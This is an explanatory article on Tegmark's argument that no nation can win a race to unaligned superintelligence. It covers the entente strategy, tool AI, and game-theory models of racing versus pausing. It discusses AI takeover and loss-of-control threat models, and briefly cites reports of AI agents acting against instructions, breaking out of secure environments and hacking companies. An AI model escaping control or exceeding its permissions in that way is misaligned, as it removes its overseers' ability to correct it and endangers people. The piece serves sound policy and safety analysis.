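# The Suicide-Race Argument: Whether Any Nation Can Win a Race to Unaligned Superintelligence

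## What the suicide-race argument says

The suicide-race argument is a position in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) policy, chiefly concerning the rivalry between the United States and China. It holds that no nation can win a race to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive tasks), because whoever built it first would lose control of it, and everyone else would lose too. The term comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies.

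On the opposite view, the first nation to build superintelligence will dominate all the others. American officials often speak this way, and *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) collects several of their statements. President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), a column, gives the reasoning of Chris Brose, the president of the defence firm Anduril. When the Soviet Union gained a lead in missiles, the United States could catch up by producing more of them. But better AI helps to build better AI, so the leader would improve faster than the follower, and the gap might never close.

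Both camps believe the first superintelligence would be decisive because AI could improve itself. They disagree about who would then be in control. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at about human level in all cognitive tasks. Tegmark sometimes speaks of a race to AGI and sometimes of a race to superintelligence. He links the two through an old argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. If Good was right, a race to AGI would end at nearly the same place as a race to superintelligence.

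Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and keep pursuing them as it grows more capable. A cleaning robot rewarded for floors that look clean is misaligned in a small way if it sweeps dirt under the carpet. Loss of control means that the AI, rather than any human group, decides what happens, which could include human extinction. The term covers a system that nobody can switch off any longer, but not a faulty program that a technician can unplug.

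In a coordinated pause, the leading nations jointly halt superintelligence development; the United States and China, for example, might both stop at an agreed level. In a unilateral pause, one nation stops while its rival remains free to continue.

The remaining terms come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest model of the AI race, two nations each decide whether to race or pause.

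One choice strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the rival does. For example, a shopkeeper who can buy the same goods from a cheaper supplier gains by switching, whatever the shop across the road does. A choice weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better, as accepting a free lottery ticket does compared with refusing it. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. When everyone drives on the right, for example, no driver gains by switching to the left.

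In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Two countries that fish the same waters face this game if each always catches more by sending extra boats, but the fish run out when both do. In a stag hunt, each side does best by matching its rival, whether the rival pauses or races. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, but a hunter who tries it alone goes hungry. Some papers call this game a trust dilemma. Which game describes the AI race depends on how bad and how likely each outcome is.

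### Tegmark's wording in 2023 and 2024

Tegmark first used the phrase "suicide race" to answer an objection. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute proposed a six-month pause on training AI models larger than GPT-4, and the loudest objection Tegmark heard was "But China!" His TIME essay the following month, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), argued that six months would not flip the geopolitical outcome. He also doubted that losing control to Chinese minds was scarier than losing it to digital minds that care nothing for humans. He wrote that the contest was "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it'".

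In October 2024, *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) defined a suicide race by contrasting it with an arms race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, Tegmark wrote, whereas in a suicide race "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the ...". He added a line from the film *WarGames*, that the only winning move is not to play. One reader objected in the comments that the winning move is agreement, which is quite different. The objection is a good one, because a nation can decline to race and still suffer the consequences if its rival continues.

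In November 2024 Tegmark put the claim more bluntly at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. The conference's own report, *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, quotes him as telling the audience that "whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control" and will ruin it for everyone. In Davies's Euronews interview from the same event, *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, he called the contest "just a suicide race" and asked who would care, after extinction, whether they had been Chinese, French or American.

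The 2023 version contains the word "probably" and the later ones do not. The difference matters because a race that is only probably suicidal leaves some chance that the first nation keeps control and gains enormously, which a government has to weigh against the danger. If the loss is certain, there is no such chance to consider.

Tegmark's own case supports the hedged version. In *The Hopium Wars* he considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone will find a way to control AGI in time if companies just keep scaling, and "overwhelmingly likely" that rapid scaling will produce AGI first. These are strong claims about probability, but the flat statements from Lisbon go beyond them. The later statements are also about AGI, whereas the TIME essay referred to superintelligence. It is harder to show that a system at about human level would escape its makers' control than to show that a far more capable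 one would, unless the first quickly becomes the second.

### The premises

Tegmark does not number his steps. Set out in order, they are:

1. Superintelligence is feasible soon.
2. It will probably arrive before anyone has solved alignment.
3. An unaligned superintelligence harms the nation that built it as much as the rival.
4. Racing makes both sides cut safety.

The argument is urgent because it claims that superintelligence is feasible soon. In 2024 Tegmark pointed out that forecasts had shortened. Five years earlier the median AI researcher had expected AGI to be decades away, but by 2024 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, had all described it as likely within five to fifteen years. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further and does not rule out AI more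 capable than any human within a year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reports that progress became drastically faster from about the summer of 2026. Tegmark himself says the exact date matters little to his argument, which depends on whether superintelligence arrives before alignment. If superintelligence were forty years off and alignment fifty, the race would be just as suicidal but less urgent.

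Most of the argument rests on the claim that alignment will come too late, which implies that the first superintelligence will probably escape control. Tegmark gives several reasons to expect this. Much of what companies call alignment consists of training language models not to say harmful things, which does not necessarily change what the systems are disposed to do. He compares it to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid that combines language models with long-term memory, databases and other software, and he regards research on controlling such hybrids as extremely primitive. Companies also spend far less on control than on capability.

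Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He rejects the possibility that a company has a secret one, because a company that loses the race is better off if the winner's AGI is under control, and so has every reason to share its plan. This assumes that firms would act on that interest even if sharing made them lose a commercial advantage. At least one insider has since conceded that a plan is lacking. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a September 2026 post by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who writes that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

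Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is not like a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. This is a fair correction to anyone who treats the danger as fixed, but it does not by itself make the danger small, because all three precautions take time and a race leaves less time for them.

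In Tegmark's argument, the race is suicidal rather than merely dangerous because an unaligned superintelligence would harm its maker and the rival equally. If it harmed only the rival, it would be a weapon, and if it harmed only its maker, the rival could wait. Tegmark expects it to harm both because the danger he describes comes from a highly competent system with different goals, not from hatred. He notes in the TIME essay that people drove the West African black rhino extinct because they were smarter and had other uses for its habitat and horns. A superintelligence with that advantage over people would have no reason to spare the citizens of the country that built it.

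The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state this more starkly in a 2025 book, quoted by the University of Texas programme Ethics Unwrapped. They argue that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die". Tegmark allows for outcomes short of extinction. In an October 2026 interview, covered in Ukrainian by InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026), he observed that people keep horses because they are useful or because people like them, and destroy ants that get in the way. Humans might find themselves in either position, and the nation that built the machine would no longer decide which.

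The last premise is about cutting safety. Tegmark writes that if the West scales quickly, this "virtually guarantees" that China will too, which in turn virtually guarantees that both will cut corners to get ahead. If so, the race adds to the danger, and a slower course would have better odds even if somebody eventually builds superintelligence. Without this premise, the others would still imply that superintelligence is dangerous, but they would give no reason to think that building it later or more slowly would be safer.

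Together, the premises imply that the first nation to finish would probably lose, along with its rival, and that both would do better if neither raced. They do not settle what one nation should do if the other will keep racing. By Tegmark's definition, a nation that stops still loses if its rival finishes. His TIME essay concluded that "No player can pause alone", in aYpassage about companies under competitive pressure.

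### The entente strategy and tool AI

*The Hopium Wars* responds to a strategy that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, call the "entente". In the passage by Amodei that Tegmark quotes, a coalition of democracies first seeks a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It secures its supply chain, scales quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition then uses AI to achieve military superiority, and offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off accepting the same bargain than fighting a superior opponent. Amodei's hopeful name for the result is an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

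Tegmark replies that the entente strategy defeats itself by calling for "scaling quickly". He argues that this amounts to racing, that China will respond by racing too, and that the likely result is an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother. He adds that the strategy's advocates agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over the world, but predict that it will not happen to them. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether alignment will be ready in time, and much less about what an unaligned superintelligence would do.

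The idea is still current. In a May 2026 policy paper on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic insisted that democracies must lead in developing AI and pointed to their large advantage in computing power. Amodei's own position has shifted, however, and by September 2026 he was calling for slower capability gains so that work on the risks could keep up. He still warned that not building AI may simply leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

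As an alternative, Tegmark proposes "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars, medical research systems and present-day military AI. Governments would allow any tool that met national safety standards, much as they allow drugs and aircraft, with light rules for harmless products and strict ones for dangerous products. Regulators already set numerical standards for the most hazardous technologies, such as a jet engine failure rate below 0.0001% per hour and a reactor meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. AGI would need a comparable guarantee. Until its makers could supply one, the standards would bar them from deploying it or developing versions they might be unable to control.

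Tegmark proposes that each country first adopt standards for its own protection, whereas arms-control proposals usually begin with a treaty. The United States and China would then harmonise their standards and together press the rest of the world to sign a moratorium on AGI that lasts until somebody solves the control problem. At Web Summit, he said Beijing would go along because Chinese leaders want to keep their power and would not let a Chinese company build something that took it from them.

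Beyond the four premises, this proposal assumes that each government would find restraint worthwhile before knowing what the other will do, which nearly makes pausing the dominant choice. If the race is a stag hunt instead, the government that regulates first takes a risk, and the governments have to agree earlier in the sequence. The proposal also relies on Tegmark's belief that AGI would for now add little value beyond what tool AI can deliver. If he is right, a nation that pauses gives up little because it can keep most of the medical and economic gains, but governments would be more tempted to continue if AGI's benefits were much larger.

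Events since 2024 only partly support his forecast. Trump's and Bessent's remarks suggest that their government expects the winner to gain, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the winner loses control. But the two governments are talking. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, wrote in mid-November that Trump and President Xi Jinping were due to continue their dialogue on AI at a summit in Shenzhen, and noted that the White House had started calling the technology "superintelligence". Meanwhile, it has become harder to distinguish controllable tools from other AI systems. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, refers to a series of recent reports of AI agents that acted against instructions, broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies.

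### The argument in public debate

The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published a post accusing both it and OpenAI of racing straight to self-improving superintelligence. According to Smith, the post drew 170 million views, and that was the week AI safety "hit the big time". The next day the Bangor Daily News, a Maine newspaper, ran an opinion piece with Tegmark's thesis as its headline, *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026).

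Critics of the race make different arguments. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, argues that China is nowhere near catching up because its companies own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If he is right, the United States has less reason to hurry, whether or not anyone can control superintelligence. Tegmark's argument would apply just as well if the two countries were equally advanced.

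*What if winning the AI race means game over?* (Dobie, 2026), a column in the New York newspaper Newsday, comes closer to Tegmark. It complains that nobody can say what winning would look like, and asks, "Does it matter who enables our extinction?" Dobie compares the contest to a 1953 cartoon in which two rivals fight over a planet until only a small chunk is left, which one of them proudly claims. He also cites a recent Politico poll in which about two-thirds of respondents agreed that AI could destroy humanity. Only 43% wanted to slow its development to improve safeguards if that meant falling behind China, while 37% did not. Many people seem to accept the danger but are still unwilling to let China get ahead.

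## When racing is the worse choice

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, people can consistently fear AI and still refuse to let China get ahead. Analysts often start from that game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. If this is the right game, a self-interested government would keep racing even if Tegmark is correct about where the race leads.

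*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race becomes a different game once loss of control is likely enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. The post adds a simple formula for how likely loss of control must be for the game to change.

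### A model with two nations

If either of the two nations races, one of them builds superintelligence, and it escapes control with probability q. If it escapes, each nation loses D. Otherwise, the nation that built it gains W and the other loses L. If both nations pause, both get 0. W, L and D are all positive, and only their ratios matter.

Each payoff is an expected value, the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A nation that races alone gains W with probability 1−q and suffers D with probability q, so it expects (1−q)W − qD. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives all four payoffs, first as formulas and then for W = L = 1 and D = 9, which makes defeat as bad as victory is good, and disaster nine times as bad as defeat.

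| A nation's situation | Its expected payoff | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 30% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | (1−q)W − qD | 0.50 | 0 | −2.0 | −9 |
| It pauses alone | −(1−q)L − qD | −1.40 | −1.80 | −3.4 | −9 |
| Both race | (1−q)(W−L)/2 − qD | −0.45 | −0.90 | −2.7 | −9 |

The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes there is only one winner, because the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it. The loser's AI therefore can't cause a disaster if the winner's is aligned, or prevent one if it isn't. The model also assumes that the probability q is the same whether one or both nations race, and whichever nation wins.

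Suppose the rival pauses. A nation that also pauses gets 0, so racing pays only if (1−q)W is larger than qD. Rearranging gives the threshold:

q* = W/(W+D)

If a rival pauses, the best reply is to race when the chance that racing ends in disaster is below q*, and to pause when it is above. If disaster is 9 times as bad as victory is good (W = 1, D = 9), this threshold is 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

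L does not appear in the formula because a nation cannot lose to a rival that has really stopped. Fear of losing, however strong, therefore cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. It does make pausing alone worse, which matters if the rival might cheat.

The loser's position is irrelevant here only because a joint pause means that nobody builds anything. If a "pause" is only a slower race, the value of second place matters. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a choice between ordinary and accelerated development in which one of two countries is certain to reach AGI, so there is a winner and a loser even if both are cautious. Accelerating improves a country's chance of coming first but lowers both countries' payoffs. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a cautious country would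 still beat an accelerating one a quarter of the time. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's chance of winning from a half to three-quarters, which is worth a quarter of the difference between the prizes, or 2. If accelerating lowers each country's payoff by less than 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers them by more, the game is a coordination game, similar to a stag hunt.

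### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

At q = 5%, the table shows a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival pauses, racing yields 0.50 instead of 0. If the rival races, racing yields −0.45 instead of −1.40. Each nation therefore races, and both end up with −0.45. A treaty to pause would give both 0, but each would gain by breaking it, so the treaty would need inspectors and penalties.

At q = 30%, racing is no longer the best response to a rival's pause. A nation that races alone expects −2.0, because its own AI is so likely to escape, compared with 0 if it also pauses. If the rival races, however, racing is still better, at −2.7 compared with −3.4 for pausing. This is a stag hunt, with one equilibrium where both nations pause and another where both race. Both prefer the first, and neither gains by leaving it. In principle, an agreement to pause would not need penalties, but each side would need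 assurance that the other had really stopped.

Each government acts on its own estimates. If American leaders put q at 30% and Chinese leaders put it at 5%, with the same values for W, L and D, China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States would then race too. A joint pause holds by itself only if each government's estimate of q is above its own threshold.

Companies and countries are racing, but that does not show which game they are in. Two nations in a stag hunt will race if each expects the other to. They may also have misjudged their interests, as Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). In her example, chess champions play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, but their effort does not make it a chess tournament. She compares the AI race to rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through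 their own gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers.

### When the rival will race anyway

The harder case for Tegmark's argument is a rival who is certain to race. Subtracting the payoff for pausing alone from the payoff when both race leaves the gain from joining in:

(1−q)(W+L)/2

This is positive at every q below 1. The disaster cost D cancels out because, in this model, a racing rival exposes both nations to the same probability of disaster whatever the other nation does. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect". Abraham and colleagues got the same result in their own model. In every game they analysed, a country that expected its rival to accelerate wanted to accelerate too.

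Pausing therefore dominates racing only at q = 1, the last column of the table, and not at 30% or 90%. Even then it dominates only weakly, because pausing yields 0 and racing yields −9 if the rival pauses, but both yield −9 if the rival races. Tegmark's line from *WarGames*, that the only winning move is not to play, is strictly true in this model only when disaster is certain.

Unless disaster is certain, the suicide-race argument depends on expected value. It can support a joint pause even when the probability of disaster is quite modest, 10% in the example, but it needs some reason to expect that the rival will pause too. Someone who believes that q is 20% and that disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good has enough reason to want a joint pause and keep to it, but not enough to stop while the other side continues.

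The unqualified argument is still roughly right when q is close to 100%. With W = L = 1, the gain from joining a racing rival is 0.70 at q = 30% but only 0.01 at q = 99%. Minor factors outside the model, such as the cost of the race itself, could outweigh a gain that small.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) used the name "suicide race" in December 2022, a few months before Tegmark's TIME essay. In her game, a player who builds loses one unit of value, and if anyone builds, every player loses ten units. If the rival builds, a player who also builds ends up with −11 and one who abstains ends up with −10. The builder's extra one-unit loss makes abstaining strictly better whatever the rival does.

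Grace then lowered the chance of disaster to 50% and let a lone builder who survives take the other player's ten units. The payoffs become 0 if neither builds, −1 for building alone, −10 for abstaining alone and −6 if both build, so each player does best by matching the other. With her numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 45% and a stag hunt when it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, each player does better by not building, whatever the other does.

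The 90% figure depends on a building cost equal to a tenth of the prize. Grace says that she made up the parameters and that the loss from extinction is more than ten times the cost of AI research. If the building cost were a thousandth of the prize, pausing would strictly dominate only if the probability of disaster were above 99.9%. Useful products along the way may also earn more than development costs, which would make the cost of racing negative. Even certain disaster at the end might then not make pausing dominant.

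Grace also reports that when she says there is no incentive to race if the prize is mutual death, her friends reply that if the other side will build anyway and there is a sliver of hope of surviving, the whole future depends on that sliver. In the two-nation model, they are right that this is an incentive to race. But they assume the other side will build regardless, and in a stag hunt each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

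### The worst case

Some people would reject this kind of arithmetic when extinction is one of the outcomes. They might prefer maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad, regardless of how likely each result is.

The worst result is 0 if both nations pause and −D if both race, assuming that disaster is worse than defeat. Under maximin, the joint pause is therefore better at any q above 0, even one in a million.

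Expected value gives the same ranking when W and L are equal, but it can differ when the gain from victory is larger than the loss from defeat. Suppose that W = 1, L = 0.5 and D = 9, perhaps because the winner shares some of the benefits. If q is below about 2.7%, both nations would then prefer a joint race to a joint pause, because the average gain from the race outweighs the risk. Game theorists call this a deadlock, even though the two sides agree. A government that followed maximin would still choose the joint pause.

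Maximin is much less useful for one nation deciding alone. The worst result is disaster whether it races or pauses, because if it pauses, its rival may still race and lose control. Comparing the next-worst results does not break the tie, since the nation can be defeated either way. The best remaining results are victory if it races and 0 if it pauses, so continuing the comparison would lead it to race, which is an odd result for a rule meant to be cautious. Maximin favours pausing only if the nation can rule out its rival racing.

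A more general drawback of maximin is that a government applying it consistently would have to treat a one-in-a-million disaster like a near-certain one, and would give up any technology that might conceivably end in catastrophe. The expected-value argument needs much weaker assumptions. Governments only have to think that disaster is worse than victory is good, and that disaster is not too unlikely.

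### Ash's objection

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes its strongest challenge from Hunter Ash, who describes himself as far from an AI safety advocate. Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is not a model for stopping AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its ability to retaliate deters attacks. But in the safety advocates' view, making an AGI and "firing" it are the same action, so a country that keeps its promise not to build one has nothing to retaliate with. If its rival secretly builds an AGI and has aligned it reasonably well, the rival wins. Ash concludes that the deterrence calculation fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

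The post replies that the 50% figure assumes disaster is only as bad as victory is good. The threshold is W/(W+D), which is 50% if D equals W but 10% if D is nine times W. Ash's fear of defeat does not raise the threshold, since L is not in the formula.

The post also disputes the contrast with nuclear weapons. Building them was a prisoner's dilemma. In the post's example, building an arsenal lowers a country's payoff by 1, but a country that has one when its rival does not can take 2. Using them is closer to a stag hunt. Suppose each side can retaliate after an attack, but striking first destroys some of the other's missiles. In the post's illustrative numbers, if its rival holds back, a country gets 0 by holding back too and −2 by striking and suffering retaliation. If its rival strikes, it gets −5 by holding back and −4 by striking too. Each side does best by matching the other, as in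 the AI race at q = 30%.

A nuclear attacker fears the victim's missiles, but a nation that breaks an AI pause fears its own AI, so the victim does not need a weapon to deter it. The post compares this to an early worry that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Calculations before the test showed that the probability was small. If it had been large enough, each government would have had a selfish reason not to build the bomb, provided the others did not build it either.

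Part of Ash's objection still holds. This deterrent works only on a rival who believes that q is high. A government confident in its own alignment work would expect to gain from racing, and a nation that had paused would have no way to respond. At q = 30%, a nation that pauses while its rival races has an expected payoff of −3.4, worse than the −2.7 from a joint race. The post shows that an agreement can be in both sides' interest at probabilities far below 50%, but not that either side could detect a secret project. It describes verification and assurance as the hard part.

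### If the loser's AI is dangerous too

So far, the assumption has been that only the winner's AI could cause a disaster. In the comments on the post, the author says that if this assumption is relaxed, joint pausing can be the only equilibrium across the whole upper range of disaster probabilities, not just when disaster is certain.

The reason is that a nation now adds a second source of danger by joining the race. Suppose that W = L, and that when both nations race and the winner keeps control, the loser's AI still causes disaster with probability k. A nation that pauses gives up an even chance of victory and accepts defeat, so it loses L on average, but it also avoids a probability k of losing D. If the other nation races, pausing is therefore better whenever k is greater than L/D, which is 1/9, or about 11%, in the running example.

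If q is 30% and k is 15%, the payoff when both sides race falls from −2.7 to about −3.6, which is below the −3.4 that pausing alone still yields. Pausing is also the best reply to a pause at this q, so it strictly dominates racing even though disaster is far from certain.

How large k could be depends on the winner's lead. A superintelligence powerful enough to subdue a rival nation could presumably also shut down that nation's AI projects, so k should be small when losing would be worst. If the lead is narrow, the loser's AI has more opportunity to escape and victory is worth less, both of which favour pausing. An advocate of racing therefore has to argue that the lead would be decisive, which was Brose's view of AI from the start.

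### If racing changes the danger

Tegmark's fourth premise, that racing makes both sides cut back on safety, contradicts the assumption that q is the same no matter who races. If two racers are more likely to lose control than one, a nation can reduce the danger by withdrawing, and can reduce it further by spending the pause on safety research that its rival also uses.

Suppose that W = L = 1, D = 9, and the probability of disaster is 30% when both nations race. A nation would do better by withdrawing only if its withdrawal lowered that probability below about 21%. If withdrawal lowered it to 15%, the nation's expected payoff would be −2.2, against −2.7 for racing. Whether one nation's withdrawal could reduce the risk that much is an empirical question, but the suicide-race argument is much stronger if it could.

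Grace built a more elaborate model in a spreadsheet, where each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one case, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking the world into a mediocre state. The rival puts everything into speed. A player who puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first, but half the value of its safety work carries over to the rival. The best strategy in this case was to go as slowly as possible, because getting the rival halfway to full safety was worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace expected most people to think racing was right here. She says the models probably aren't very good, and their results depend heavily on how much of the safety work the rival adopts.

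*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the pausing side a different advantage. In its model, a racer has a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, and a pauser has none. The pauser can still win because a pause in this model means development with maximum safety, which is slower but does not stop. A safe victory is worth 1 and, when the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0.

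By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, if two states are equally capable and fairly sure what superintelligence will require, one that pauses has about an 18% chance of beating one that races. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply once a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the rival races, that threshold rises to about 8.9. Above 8.9, pausing is best whatever the rival does, which they call "Safe Harmony". Between the two thresholds, each state should match the other, and below 1.6, both should race. When one state is ahead, there is a fourth possible outcome, in which it is rational for the leader to pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

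These results show that a slower, safer programme can be the best reply to a reckless one even when disaster is fairly unlikely. They do not apply to a complete halt, because a nation that has stopped cannot win. If the pauser loses its 18% chance of winning and the rival stays just as dangerous, racing is again the better reply to a racer, as in the two-nation model.

Racing looks better to a nation that believes its own side is safer. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can at least do it more carefully than Bob. Bob may well think the same about himself, and they cannot both be right. In the two-nation model, if a nation puts its own q at 20% and its rival's at 40%, the gain from joining a racing rival rises to 1.6, from 0.7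 when both were at 30%.

### If the nations can stop and start

Real governments can revise their choices over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk grows as the gap widens.

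When risk is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium, but a lasting joint slowdown between evenly placed rivals is not. When risk is intermediate, both racing and pacing (holding back so that safety can catch up) are equilibria. When risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The low-risk case resembles the prisoner's dilemma and the intermediate case resembles the stag hunt, but here racing stops being an equilibrium well before disaster is certain.

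This happens because the leading firm's progress determines the danger. If that firm stops, the gap between capability and safety begins to close, at least until its rival catches up. It can also restart at any time, so stopping does not commit it to losing. A nation that pauses in the one-off model has neither advantage. The firm behind has much less reason to hold back, since its progress adds nothing to the danger until it takes the lead. In the pacing equilibrium, it keeps racing until it catches up.

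Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain, but neither guarantees it. Fudenberg and Koh found that even if safety research advanced at nearly the maximum speed of capabilities progress, two firms might still race because each expected the other to.

### If a pause leads to safe AI later

In the original model a joint pause is worth 0, as though the nations gave up superintelligence for good. Tegmark's proposed moratorium would last only until somebody solved the control problem. Suppose that a joint pause eventually brings each nation safe AI worth R today, after allowing for the delay and for the chance that it never arrives. Racing alone then has to beat R instead of 0, and the threshold falls to:

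q* = (W−R)/(W+D)

With W = 1 and D = 9, an R of 0.5 halves the threshold to 5%, and an R of 0.9 lowers it to 1%. If the later benefits are worth as much as winning now, a nation should never break a joint pause, however safe it believes its own AI to be. The more each side expects to receive later, the less it gains by defecting now, so the pause's advocates have a stake in the benefits of AI as well as its dangers.

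R can also be negative. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* noted that early superintelligence might allow an individual decision-maker to live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who thought this way might count a long pause as a serious loss. If R were −1, the threshold would double to 20%.

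## How likely the winner is to lose control

Most results in the two-nation model depended on q, the probability that the first superintelligence escapes control, given that somebody builds it while racing a rival. People usually quote p(doom) instead, an informal term for their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. A person's p(doom) can be far from their q.

### How q differs from p(doom)

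A p(doom) for a given date accounts for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence by then. Suppose a forecaster puts AI takeover within ten years at 10%, and superintelligence within ten years at 50%. If only a superintelligence could take over, then q, the chance that the winner loses control, is 10% divided by 50%, or 20%. Since the probability of superintelligence is at most 100%, q can't be lower than the forecaster's probability of takeover.

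"Doom" may also cover different events from q. Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Experts also worry that people will use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. A plague that terrorists designed with AI's help would count towards many people's p(doom) but not towards q, because an AI would not be in charge. Someone who counts only extinction leaves out futures where people survive under an AI's rule, which q includes.

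Most forecasters also do not assume an all-out race. They average over what companies and governments might do, so someone who expects regulators to step in will give a figure lower than their own q. Holden Karnofsky writes in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an older essay on the blog Cold Takes, that the hopes look much better if projects move cautiously instead of racing.

Recent figures from Paul Christiano, who heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, show how large the gap can be. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about AI takeover in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly worse than 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development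 did not slow. Dividing 10% by one-third gives 30%, and his q for a race should be higher, because his 10% allows for some precautions. Christiano did not do this division himself, and it is rough because, for example, a superintelligence built in the eleventh month might not take over until the following year.

### Tegmark's reasons for a high figure

Tegmark starts from the claim that AGI is closer than any method of controlling it. In *The Hopium Wars*, he points out that flying machines were easier to build than mechanical birds, and argues that engineers have likewise found it easier to build thinking machines than to understand the human brain. They can therefore build a highly capable system without knowing how it works.

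Tegmark describes two ways to keep a smarter system from taking over. Developers could constrain it, for instance through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. Or they could align it so well that it needs no constraints, but then its goals would have to stay aligned as it improved itself from human level to far beyond. Tegmark's research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, and he doubts that either method will be ready in time. He cites Alan Turing, who argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should then expect them to take control. On this view, humans lose control by default, and the lack of any published plan to prevent this is alarming.

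The third reason is that nobody can supply the kind of safety guarantee that regulators demand in other industries. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, cites American limits of one in 100,000 per flying hour for aircraft fatalities and one in 10,000 per year for reactor core damage. These limits are looser than the ones Tegmark gave in 2024, but a 10% chance of losing control would still be a thousand times the yearly limit for a reactor.

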